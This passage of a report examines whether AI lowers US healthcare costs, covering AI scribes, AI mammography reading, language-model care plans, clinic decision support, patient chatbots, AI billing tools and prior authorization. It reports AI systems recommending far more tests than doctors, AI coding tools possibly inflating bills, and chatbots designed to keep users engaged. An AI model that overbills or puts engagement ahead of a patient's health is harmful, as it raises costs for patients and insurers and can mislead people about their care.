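A hospital gains financially only if the average user's extra revenue of $167 a month exceeds the subscription price. Sacra, a market research firm, puts the price of Nabla at $119 a month, Abridge at about $2,500 a year ($208 a month) and DAX Copilot at $600 a month. The extra revenue would pay for Nabla, fall $41 a month short for Abridge and cover about 28% of the cost of DAX. Large buyers may negotiate discounts. Commure's *AI Medical Scribe Pricing* lists the company's own basic scribe from $59 a month, and products for large organisations at $400 to $700 or more.

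Rotenstein and colleagues consider their revenue figure conservative because they valued visits at Medicare rates, and private insurers usually pay more. However, the figure ignores the cost of treating the extra patients, and some of the revenue may come from higher billing codes instead of extra visits. Axios' *Early evidence shows AI scribes reduce burnout, but without financial improvement* (2025) reported that PHTI's task force members, who were early users, had not seen significant financial improvements.

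Even where the scribe pays for itself this way, it doesn't make healthcare cheaper for insurers and patients, because they pay the $167.

Replacing human scribes saves money more directly. After its trial, the University of Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say lowered costs by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. The system had 556 clinicians using Abridge at the time, whose subscriptions would cost about $1.4 million a year at Sacra's price. If the $4.4 million is also a yearly figure, the net saving is around $3 million, before the cost of training and technical support. The saving came from paying for fewer scribes, not from doctors working faster, so hospitals that never paid for human scribes can't repeat it.

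### Where the rest of the time went

Some of the saved time went into other computer work. In the five-centre study, documentation time fell by 16 minutes, but total time in the record system fell by only 13.4. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent the difference on tasks such as checking notes, answering patients' messages and reviewing test results. Kaiser's doctors also spent slightly more time on their inboxes.

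AI note-taking tools don't seem to have reduced doctors' after-hours work much. The five-centre study found no significant change in computer work outside scheduled hours. The Wisconsin trial initially found a reduction of half an hour per day, but the result lost statistical significance when researchers removed the top 3% of daily measurements, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

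Doctors who use the tools may give more of their time to the patient in the room. In Kaiser's survey of 118 patients, 47% thought their doctor had spent less time looking at the screen, and 39% said the doctor had spent more time talking to them.

### Could less burnout save money?

The evidence that scribes make doctors feel better is stronger than the evidence that they save much time. In the Wisconsin trial, the burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, or about 20% according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). The UCLA trial found an improvement of about 7% with either product, even though DAX had no clear effect on time. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* describes a before-and-after study in which the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days.

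All of these results come from surveys of doctors who knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have inflated their answers. In the UCSF study, 86.5% of surveyed doctors believed the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but the size of the reduction they perceived had no significant relationship to the measured change. Not having to remember and type everything may be a relief even when it saves no time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest time savings are unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout.

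Less burnout would save hospitals money if fewer doctors left or cut their hours. PHTI puts the cost of burnout-related turnover and reduced hours at $4.6 billion a year, or about $5,000 for each practising doctor in the United States. If a 20% fall in burnout scores cut that cost by 20%, a scribe would save about $1,000 per doctor per year. Together with the extra revenue of about $2,000, that would cover an Abridge subscription.

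Nobody has yet shown that AI scribes reduce turnover. PHTI judged in 2025 that it was too early to tell. A six-week survey of 162 clinicians at Mass General Brigham found no change in their intention to leave. Microsoft, which sells the product, reports that 62% of 879 clinicians said they were less likely to leave. In Wisconsin, researchers interviewed ten participants, most of them heavy users, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the tool.

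Hospitals may also have to choose between the returns from more visits and those from lower turnover. A commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* warns that they could waste the benefits by filling the saved time with more visits. Even the full $4.6 billion that lower turnover could save is less than 0.1% of US health spending.

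## Can AI take over screening, diagnosis and medical advice at lower cost?

Writing notes is a small part of what a medical visit costs. Larger savings would have to come from clinical work, such as reading scans, running tests and deciding on treatment. AI could lower the cost of that work by replacing one of several people who do the same job, by carrying out a narrow test without a clinician, or by advising a clinician or patient. The strongest evidence that AI saves labour comes from breast screening in countries where two radiologists read every scan. AI advice looks less promising so far, because it hasn't shortened visits and AI systems tend to recommend more tests than doctors do.

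### Replacing one of two readers in breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could take over some of this reading. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas.

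| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI caught more cancers without more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

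ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. When two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, 100 women need 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves about 112. The software therefore replaced 0.88 of a reading per woman, which is most of the second radiologist's work. A screening programme saves money on reading if the software costs less per woman than 88% of what the programme pays for one radiologist's reading.

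This saving is possible only where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually does, so screening 100 women takes 100 readings. The Swedish arrangement would raise that to about 112. American clinics could still use AI to catch more cancers, but they would pay for the software without saving on radiologists. To save much labour there, AI would have to clear some scans without a radiologist, which the Swedish trial did not test.

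Even in Sweden, less reading may not lower spending, because radiologists may use the time to read other scans. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers see staff shortages as a particular reason to adopt AI.

The extra cancers also affect costs. The trial's figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer cancers appear between screenings. Because participants were assigned at random, both groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would have turned up at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Finding a dangerous cancer early may avoid expensive treatment, but treating a harmless one only adds to spending. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography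 detected more cancers during screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls for studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness.

### When AI does a test alone

An AI system that works without a clinician could save more per test because nobody has to check each result. The best-known example is screening for diabetic eye disease. A camera photographs the back of the eye, and software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. In *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?*, Ercole (2026) cites a 2023 trial by Michael Abramoff and colleagues in which an autonomous AI system raised the productivity of a specialist clinic. Ercole attributes such gains to both the AI's abilities and the way a clinic divides up its work.

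A hypothetical clinic shows why the division of work matters. Suppose an eye specialist costs $240 an hour and examines eight people with diabetes in that time, or $30 each. Software that costs $20 per patient tests all eight first and clears six.

| | Software | Specialist | Total for eight patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist examines everyone | $0 | $240 | $240 |
| Software clears six, specialist examines two | $160 | $60 | $220 |
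| Software tests everyone, specialist still examines everyone | $160 | $240 | $400 |

The software is equally accurate in the last two rows, but it saves $20 in one and adds $160 to costs in the other. It also saves nothing if it costs more than $22.50 per patient, three-quarters of the price of an examination. As with note-taking tools, any saving depends on what the clinic does with the freed time.

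Adjusting drug doses is another narrow task AI can do. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI system to adjust their insulin. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. Finding the right dose takes repeated small changes, and each would otherwise need a clinician's attention.

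Most clinical work is harder to hand over completely. Ercole had a large language model score the tasks in American health occupations from 0 to 5 by how much effort they take to coordinate, including finding information, reaching decisions and checking work. Clinicians' tasks averaged 3.35 and other health workers' tasks averaged 2.79. These scores are rough because the model was given only short descriptions of each task. But Ercole's point about costs is plausible, that an AI tool may reduce the time a clinician spends looking for information and increase the time someone spends checking its answers.

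### What AI systems recommend for ordinary patients

A diagnosis costs more than the clinician's time, because the clinician also decides which tests, drugs and referrals someone has to pay for. The most direct measurement of how AI affects these added costs is a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026. It covered 24 AI systems and 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, and the AI recommendations cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' choices, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

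Each AI system read a patient's presenting information and wrote a plan. Separate language models then picked out the orders in the AI plans and in the treating doctors' recorded plans. The researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) gives the averages for the 20 general-purpose systems. The referral figures here are the total cost minus the cost of tests.

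| Cost per visit | Doctors | AI systems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 | $105 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 | $112 |
| Total | $97 | $314 | $217 |

Even the cheapest AI system averaged $209 per visit, more than twice as much as the doctors, and the most expensive averaged $599. Systems built for medicine were no less expensive. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medications as the doctors did.

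Much of the gap came from the 66.5% of visits in which doctors ordered no tests. The AI systems ordered tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system. These were often routine panels, such as a blood count, cholesterol or thyroid function. The researchers compare the extra testing to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The AI systems were also at a disadvantage because they had to write a complete plan from a written note. A doctor can examine the patient, ask another question, or suggest coming back in a week if the symptoms persist. The AI systems could do none of this, so a blood test may have been their only way to rule something out. A system that could talk to the patient might recommend fewer tests.

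Nobody carried out the extra tests, so the study can't show how many would have found an illness or avoided expensive treatment later. Some probably would have, because nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included orders the doctor had left out. But the $217 does not include the cost of following up false alarms. Doctors may also have ordered things they didn't record in the note, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

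The $217 is also a difference in recommendations, which a clinician can reject. The researchers think the full $217 would be a risk mainly if AI systems made decisions without a clinician who had seen the patient. But if doctors accepted just 1% of the extra recommendations by value, insurers and patients would pay $2.17 more per visit. That is slightly more than the $2 the clinic saved in the earlier example, where a tool cut note-writing time by 10% for a $200 visit.

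### Getting AI systems to order less

The researchers also tried telling the AI systems to be cost-conscious, or to be extremely unwilling to spend money. Both instructions made the plans cheaper, but they still cost more than the doctors' plans.

Results are better for difficult cases. Medical Economics reports that Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, working within an $8,000 budget, was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 hard cases, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would normally use for a hard case, so the comparison favours the AI system.

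The type of case probably explains much of the difference from the *NEJM AI* study. A patient with a rare disease needs tests, and a system that chooses the right ones can avoid many useless ones. Most patients at an ordinary clinic don't have a rare disease, and the cheapest good decision is often to order nothing. Ordinary visits are far more common, so an AI system that saves money on hard cases could still raise total spending.

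Training can also make a model's diagnoses more accurate, though it can raise the cost of testing. *MedAction* (2026) describes a language model trained to investigate a case over several rounds of tests. On 100 hard simulated cases, the model got 70% of diagnoses right with tests costing an average of $1,011 per case. Before this training, its tests cost only $841 per case because it stopped investigating sooner, but it got just 46% right. OpenAI's older o3-mini got 62% right at $1,162. The experiment did not include doctors.

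The tendency to recommend more tests has also appeared in cancer care. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* evaluated two fairly small language models alongside the specialists who jointly plan patients' treatment. One model recommended PET-CT, an expensive type of scan, for multiple patients. It never recommended palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms when a cure is unlikely, and instead suggested further investigation.

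How much an AI system should spend on care is partly a question of values. Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at UCSF, argues that systems designed to do the best for each individual would put society on a path to bankruptcy, while systems that weigh cost by default would provoke accusations of "AI death panels". He proposes that AI tools show clinicians several options and the trade-offs of each (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*). This would make the choice visible but wouldn't necessarily make care cheaper, because a doctor who is paid for each test or worries about being sued could still choose the most expensive option.

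### AI advice in working clinics

Trials in working clinics can show what clinicians do with AI advice, and some of the largest have taken place in Africa. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the clinician's entries during the visit. The tool shows green if it finds no concern, yellow if it has optional advice, and red if the clinician must read a warning before continuing.

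*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool used an OpenAI model, and most of the research team came from Penda and OpenAI.

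A later randomised trial at Penda measured patients' health more carefully and also measured some costs. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the result was still compatible with no effect.

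The model cost $0.04 per patient to run. Patients in the AI group spent an average of $0.15 less on antibiotics, out of nearly $4. If the clinics passed on only the cost of running the model, patients would save a net $0.11 each, or about $40,000 a year across Penda's more than 1,000 daily visits. Building the tool, training staff and supporting it would cost extra.

This is one of the few results in which AI lowered patients' spending without anyone having to renegotiate a price, but it is uncertain. The margin of error on antibiotic spending runs from $0.04 to $0.25, so the net saving could be zero. Agweyu and colleagues also made this comparison after the trial. Spending on almost all other types of medication was similar in the two groups, and one difference among many comparisons can easily arise by chance.

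AI Consult saved no staff time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and visits with AI may have been slightly longer. This is unsurprising, since the tool was designed to catch mistakes and the clinician still did the whole visit. Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model might give better advice, but it would not shorten visits unless the clinic also changed the clinician's tasks.

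### Can AI help less-trained staff replace doctors?

AI advice could save much more if it let health workers with less training do doctors' work. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers assessed 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. For safety, nobody acted on these plans. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patients, and later judged the health worker's two plans without being told which one had used AI.

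The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their choice of tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the revised plans were no closer to the doctors' plans than the original plans were, and the doctors saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Some measures improved slightly. For example, the share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points.

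The study also offers evidence on whether the extra tests would have helped, which the *NEJM AI* study could not provide. The researchers arranged laboratory tests for patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them, so they could check whether the AI had directed tests to the people who were ill.

| Condition | Tested by health worker alone | Tested by health worker with AI | Tested by doctor | Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result |
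|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

With AI, the health workers planned fewer malaria tests and more of the other two, but they did not detect significantly more disease. The share of patients who had anaemia but did not get a test for it fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%. Nearly all the added tests went to people without the condition. Across all types of test, the number that doctors considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, even though the model's instructions discouraged excessive testing.

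Doctors are an imperfect standard, since they also failed to test most of the patients with anaemia. Their advantage was lower cost, because they missed about as many cases as the health workers did on their own but ordered only about half as many tests for each condition.

The health workers were also poor at filtering the model's advice. They followed about a third of its recommendations, which averaged 3.75 per patient, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plan closer to the doctor's. This weakens the assumption that a human in charge will reject unnecessary tests recommended by an AI system, at least when that person has less training than a doctor.

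The Kano results also raise a question about the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues found. Three academic doctors in Kano who reviewed the written plans for 59 patients judged that AI had reduced the share of plans with errors by about 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met the same patients saw a reduction of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. If AI helps someone write a more complete note, a reviewer who sees only the note may rate the care more highly. But much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, and Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that the academic doctors, who had more training, may have better understood its long-term risks.

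### Advice for patients

A chatbot that answers a medical question could save the whole cost of a doctor's visit if the patient would otherwise have gone. It could also persuade people to seek care when they would have stayed at home.

Suppose 1,000 people have a minor symptom, and without a chatbot 200 of them would see a doctor. If a chatbot reassures a fifth of those 200, it prevents 40 visits. If it also advises the other 800 to get checked and 5% of them do, it creates 40 visits, leaving the total unchanged. Because most people with minor symptoms don't see a doctor, even slightly overcautious advice can increase the total. The extra visits may lead to tests and prescriptions.

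Advice that keeps people away from care has risks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. The following month, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that it failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of cases that clinicians considered emergencies (reported in Catherman, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to send patients to the emergency room*). Missing an emergency saves the price of a visit that day but can lead to a longer hospital stay or death. The figure covers only emergencies, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot sent people with minor problems to a doctor.

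Part of the difficulty is how people describe their symptoms. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a doctor who directs a UCSF programme on diagnosis, stresses that clinicians are trained to diagnose from incomplete and disorganised information. He advises patients not to use public chatbots to diagnose themselves or decide how urgently they need care. He expects the models to improve, but argues that they should be judged on how they perform with actual patients deciding where to go.

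Commercial incentives could also lead chatbots to increase the use of care. Owens and Bettelheim report Wachter's concern that companies build chatbots "to be sticky", meaning that they keep users engaged, which is not always best for a patient's health. A chatbot that keeps suggesting further possibilities may hold a worried user's attention and send them to a doctor. An insurer or clinic paid a fixed amount per patient would have the opposite incentive, because it keeps more of that money when patients use less care.

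## Do AI billing and authorization tools raise medical costs?

Hospitals, doctors and insurers have bought AI tools to handle medical bills and requests for insurance approval. So far, the billing tools have probably raised spending slightly, because they help providers charge more for the same care. The approval tools make each request cheaper to handle, but the Peterson Health Technology Institute found no evidence by April 2026 that they had lowered the total cost. There is plenty of paperwork to cut. The institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) puts administrative waste in American healthcare at about $350 billion a year, or roughly 7% of health spending. Most of it comes from needless complexity, such as rules that differ between insurers, and the rest from fraud and abuse.

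### How a visit becomes a payment

A US doctor's bill for an office visit starts with the doctor's note about the visit. The doctor, a professional coder or software uses the note to choose a code from level 1 (simplest) to level 5 (most complex), based on factors such as how many problems the doctor dealt with and how risky the treatment is. Each code is worth a set number of relative value units (RVUs), a measure of work used to price doctors' services, and the insurer pays a fixed amount per RVU. Medicare paid about $32 per RVU in 2025.

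Suppose a patient with diabetes comes in with a sore knee, and the doctor also reviews her blood sugar results and changes her medication. The doctor's hurried note mentions only the knee, so the clinic bills a level 3 visit. An AI scribe would have recorded the whole conversation and included the diabetes in the note, so the clinic could have billed level 4. If the two levels are worth 3 and 4 RVUs, the payment rises from $96 to $128. A patient who pays 20% of the bill owes $26 instead of $19 for the same visit.

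If an AI scribe raised the billing level of one visit in sixteen by one step, insurers and patients would pay an average of $2 more per visit, the same amount the clinic in the earlier example saved on note-writing.

Hospitals usually receive one payment for a whole admission. The amount depends on the diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based mainly on the patient's illness or operation. Many DRGs have higher-paying tiers for patients with complications or other illnesses. If a patient admitted for a stroke also has kidney disease, adding that diagnosis to the claim can raise the payment. Software can search test results and notes for such diagnoses much faster than a human coder can.

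Coding intensity is how severe or complex the billed diagnoses and visits are for a given group of patients. It rises when doctors write more complete notes, or when providers upcode, meaning they bill for more complexity than the patient's condition or care justifies. In the diabetes example, level 4 is the correct code and the clinic had been undercharging, but the insurer still pays more for the same care.

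### What doctors bill after getting a scribe

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at UCSF who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. Relative to the others, adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, which would be worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit, or about $1.30.

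Most of the extra billing seems to come from seeing more patients. The study's 1.9 million visits average about ten per doctor per week. At that rate, an extra 0.04 RVUs per visit adds only 0.4 RVUs a week, about a quarter of the weekly increase. This is a rough calculation, since adopters may have had busier clinics than average.

The doctors chose whether to use the scribe, and Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the higher payment per visit reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but the data end in April 2025, before some large insurers began cutting payments for complex visits.

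Companies that sell scribes report much larger gains. PHTI describes a health system where level 5 visits rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7% among established patients, bringing in an average of $1,004 more per provider per month. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF figure, but it comes from a report on the financial returns from Suki, a commercial scribe. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an 11% rise in doctors' work RVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia, published by the vendor Abridge. They also cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Vendors have an incentive to publicise their most successful customers, so the UCSF result is a better guide to what a typical doctor gains.

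### The Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis

Most of the evidence on hospital bills comes from insurers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) covers admissions between April 2022 and March 2025 for Blue Cross Blue Shield companies with about 62 million members. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals where coding intensity grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others.

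The researchers then looked for a diagnosis that should affect the patient's treatment. They chose anaemia from blood loss in women giving birth, because doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which appears on the claim. The table shows the share of maternity admissions with this diagnosis and the share with a transfusion.

| | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
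|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing group, anaemia diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by half, from a very low level. These hospitals went from five diagnoses per transfusion to ten, while the others stayed at about seven. That would fit hospitals that used to miss some cases and now record too many.

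A diagnosis of this anaemia can be correct even if the patient didn't get a transfusion. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), whose members work in hospital finance, points out in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat the condition with iron or simply monitor it.

An audit provides more direct evidence of upcoding. One Blue Cross company examined maternity records from a hospital system where anaemia diagnoses had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for anaemia. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the system's new mothers had the condition. But the insurer did the audit with its own obstetrician. It also picked one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, so the result can't be applied to hospitals in general.

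The anaemia diagnosis alone added an estimated $22 million to spending. Wennberg and colleagues give this figure for the whole study period, while the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives it for one year. The association's article also suggests that AI coding tools may explain about $663 million of inpatient spending, and that more aggressive coding may account for at least $1.67 billion of insurers' outpatient spending.

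The researchers did not observe whether AI had produced any particular bill. They inferred its role from the timing, surveys showing that more hospitals were using it, and announcements by hospitals and vendors. The association looked across the country for hospitals whose billing resembled that of known AI users, but a hospital that had hired more human coders could show the same pattern. The association also mentions one facility where complexity rose 6.7% after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9% elsewhere in the state, but a single example could easily be unusual.

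Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding intensity. They compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–23 level. This method removes the effect of higher prices, but it counts every increase in complexity as coding intensity, including any caused by patients being sicker.

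### The "$1 billion" figure

In September 2026 the association estimated that Blue Cross companies had paid an extra $942 million for more complex hospital admissions over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Reuters reported the estimate in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). About $653 million of it came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33%. Diagnoses of anaemia again increased without a rise in transfusions. The period overlaps with that of the March analysis, so the two sets of estimates shouldn't be added together.

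Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that some of the change might be correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Companies that make the tools say they are correcting years of incomplete records (LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

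Even if AI caused all of the $942 million over two years, that would be less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people these companies insure. Nearly 70% of health plans' actuaries surveyed by the consultancy PwC named AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs for 2027, but PwC ranked causes by how far they departed from past trends, according to DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). Labour, supplies and greater use of care still account for more of the 9% rise that PwC expects in the cost of employer plans than AI tools do.

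### Sicker patients, better records or upcoding?

Hospitals reject the insurers' account. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes rising coding intensity to changes in the coding rules, an ageing population, more chronic disease, and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals, which leaves them with sicker patients. As evidence, the association says the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024.

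The index is weak evidence here because hospitals' own billing codes determine it. If hospitals record more diagnoses for the same patients, the index rises.

These explanations don't fit the maternity data well either. Populations age slowly and new coding rules apply to every hospital, yet use of the anaemia diagnosis tripled at some hospitals in under three years and hardly changed at others. Births also haven't moved out of hospitals. Sicker patients may better explain the slower rise in complex admissions at the other 90% of hospitals.

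Incomplete records are a more convincing explanation. The hospitals with the fastest growth started at 4.0%, compared with 7.9% at other hospitals. Catching up would account for nearly half of their 8.3-point rise. The rest took them well above the other hospitals, which could mean upcoding or unusually thorough records. Hannah Neprash, a health economist quoted by HFMA, also thinks the truth is probably somewhere between more complex care and higher charges for the same care.

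The hospital association also accuses insurers of upcoding. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each older or disabled member, with more for those who have more recorded illnesses. The federal Medicare Payment Advisory Commission reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers, far more than Blue Cross's estimates of what hospitals' coding cost its companies. These overpayments are a good reason to be wary of insurers' claims about honest billing, but they don't show whether hospitals overcharge.

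Coding intensity was also rising before hospitals had generative AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study covering 2012 to 2016 and a federal investigation covering 2014 to 2019, which both found that hospitals were increasingly billing for severe cases. HFMA describes a Trilliant Health study of six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Their visits shifted towards higher-paying codes between 2018 and 2024, but new rules for coding office visits took effect in 2021.

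To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each hospital started using AI for coding, compare it with similar hospitals that didn't, and have independent doctors check a random sample of records. The UCSF study had adoption dates and a comparison group but didn't check the records. The Blue Cross audit checked records, but only at one extreme hospital system.

If the price of each code stays the same, the new codes raise spending even when they are accurate. Their accuracy matters a lot for judging hospitals' honesty, but less for the size of the bill. The extra spending might be worthwhile if better records led to better treatment or directed money to hospitals with sicker patients.

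### Who loses from downcoding

Some insurers have responded by downcoding, or moving a billed visit or admission to a cheaper category. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the record clearly supported the higher code, according to Dai and colleagues. Other insurers use software to find doctors who bill for more complex visits than colleagues with similar patients do.

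The American Hospital Association objects that insurers often make these cuts without reading the medical record, then reverse many of them on appeal. Appeals add administrative work, which the tools were meant to reduce. An appeal may not be worth the trouble for a small practice, since the clinic in the diabetes example would be disputing $32. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked CMS in a March letter to curb inappropriate downcoding, but also recommended that vendors test AI coding tools for made-up information.

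Providers without AI can lose revenue even if they never increased their charges. Suppose an insurer pays two clinics $1 million a year each. One buys an AI tool that raises its billing by 5%, and the insurer then lowers its rates for both clinics by 2.4% to return to its original budget.

| | Before AI | After one clinic adopts it | After the rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with AI | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,024,000 |
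| Clinic without AI | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $976,000 |
| Insurer's total | $2,000,000 | $2,050,000 | $2,000,000 |

The insurer's spending is back where it started, but the clinic without AI has lost $24,000 because the cuts were across the board. Downcoding only unjustified bills would avoid this. PHTI warns that the providers without these tools tend to be small, rural or independent. They would then have a strong reason to buy AI to recover their losses, which would raise billing again.

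Nobody yet knows how much downcoding lowers total spending. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their downcoding policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. Until insurers recover the extra money they pay because of higher coding intensity, employers and workers cover it through premiums, and patients cover it through their share of each bill.

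### Why cheaper approvals can cost more

Prior authorization is the approval an insurer requires before it will cover a treatment. Insurers use it to prevent unnecessary care, and PHTI cites estimates that it reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. It also creates a lot of work. More than 5,000 procedure codes need approval from at least one of four large US insurers, but only 3% of those codes need it from all four. Just 40% of requests are automated, and most of the others go by phone or fax.

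Each time a provider submits an authorization request, the provider spends $20 to $30 and the insurer spends $40 to $50, for a total of $60 to $80. Medicare Advantage insurers alone made nearly 53 million decisions on requests in 2024. If each decision involved one submission, the combined cost to providers and insurers would be $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion.

AI can reduce the cost of authorization requests for both providers and insurers. Providers use it to fill in forms, explain why a treatment is necessary and write appeals, while insurers use it to sort requests and help reviewers reach decisions. But the total cost also depends on how many submissions each request takes. If software halved the cost of a submission from $60–$80 to $30–$40, but a request took three submissions instead of one, the total would rise to $90–$120.

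Several participants at a January 2026 PHTI workshop said that "bot wars" had begun, in which providers' and insurers' software send each other automated messages. One provider complained that their review queue kept growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions". These are anecdotes, and PHTI did not measure how common the problem is.

Cheaper reviews also give insurers a reason to require approval for more services. Suppose an insurer is considering requiring approval for a $300 test and expects to reject one request in ten. Rejections would save it an average of $30 per request, which isn't worthwhile if each review costs $45. If AI cuts the cost of a review to $10, the insurer gains $20 per request. But the clinic has to spend $25 on each request, which it didn't need to make before. Together they spend $35 on paperwork to avoid $30 of care, so the requirement raises total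 costs even though it saves the insurer money.

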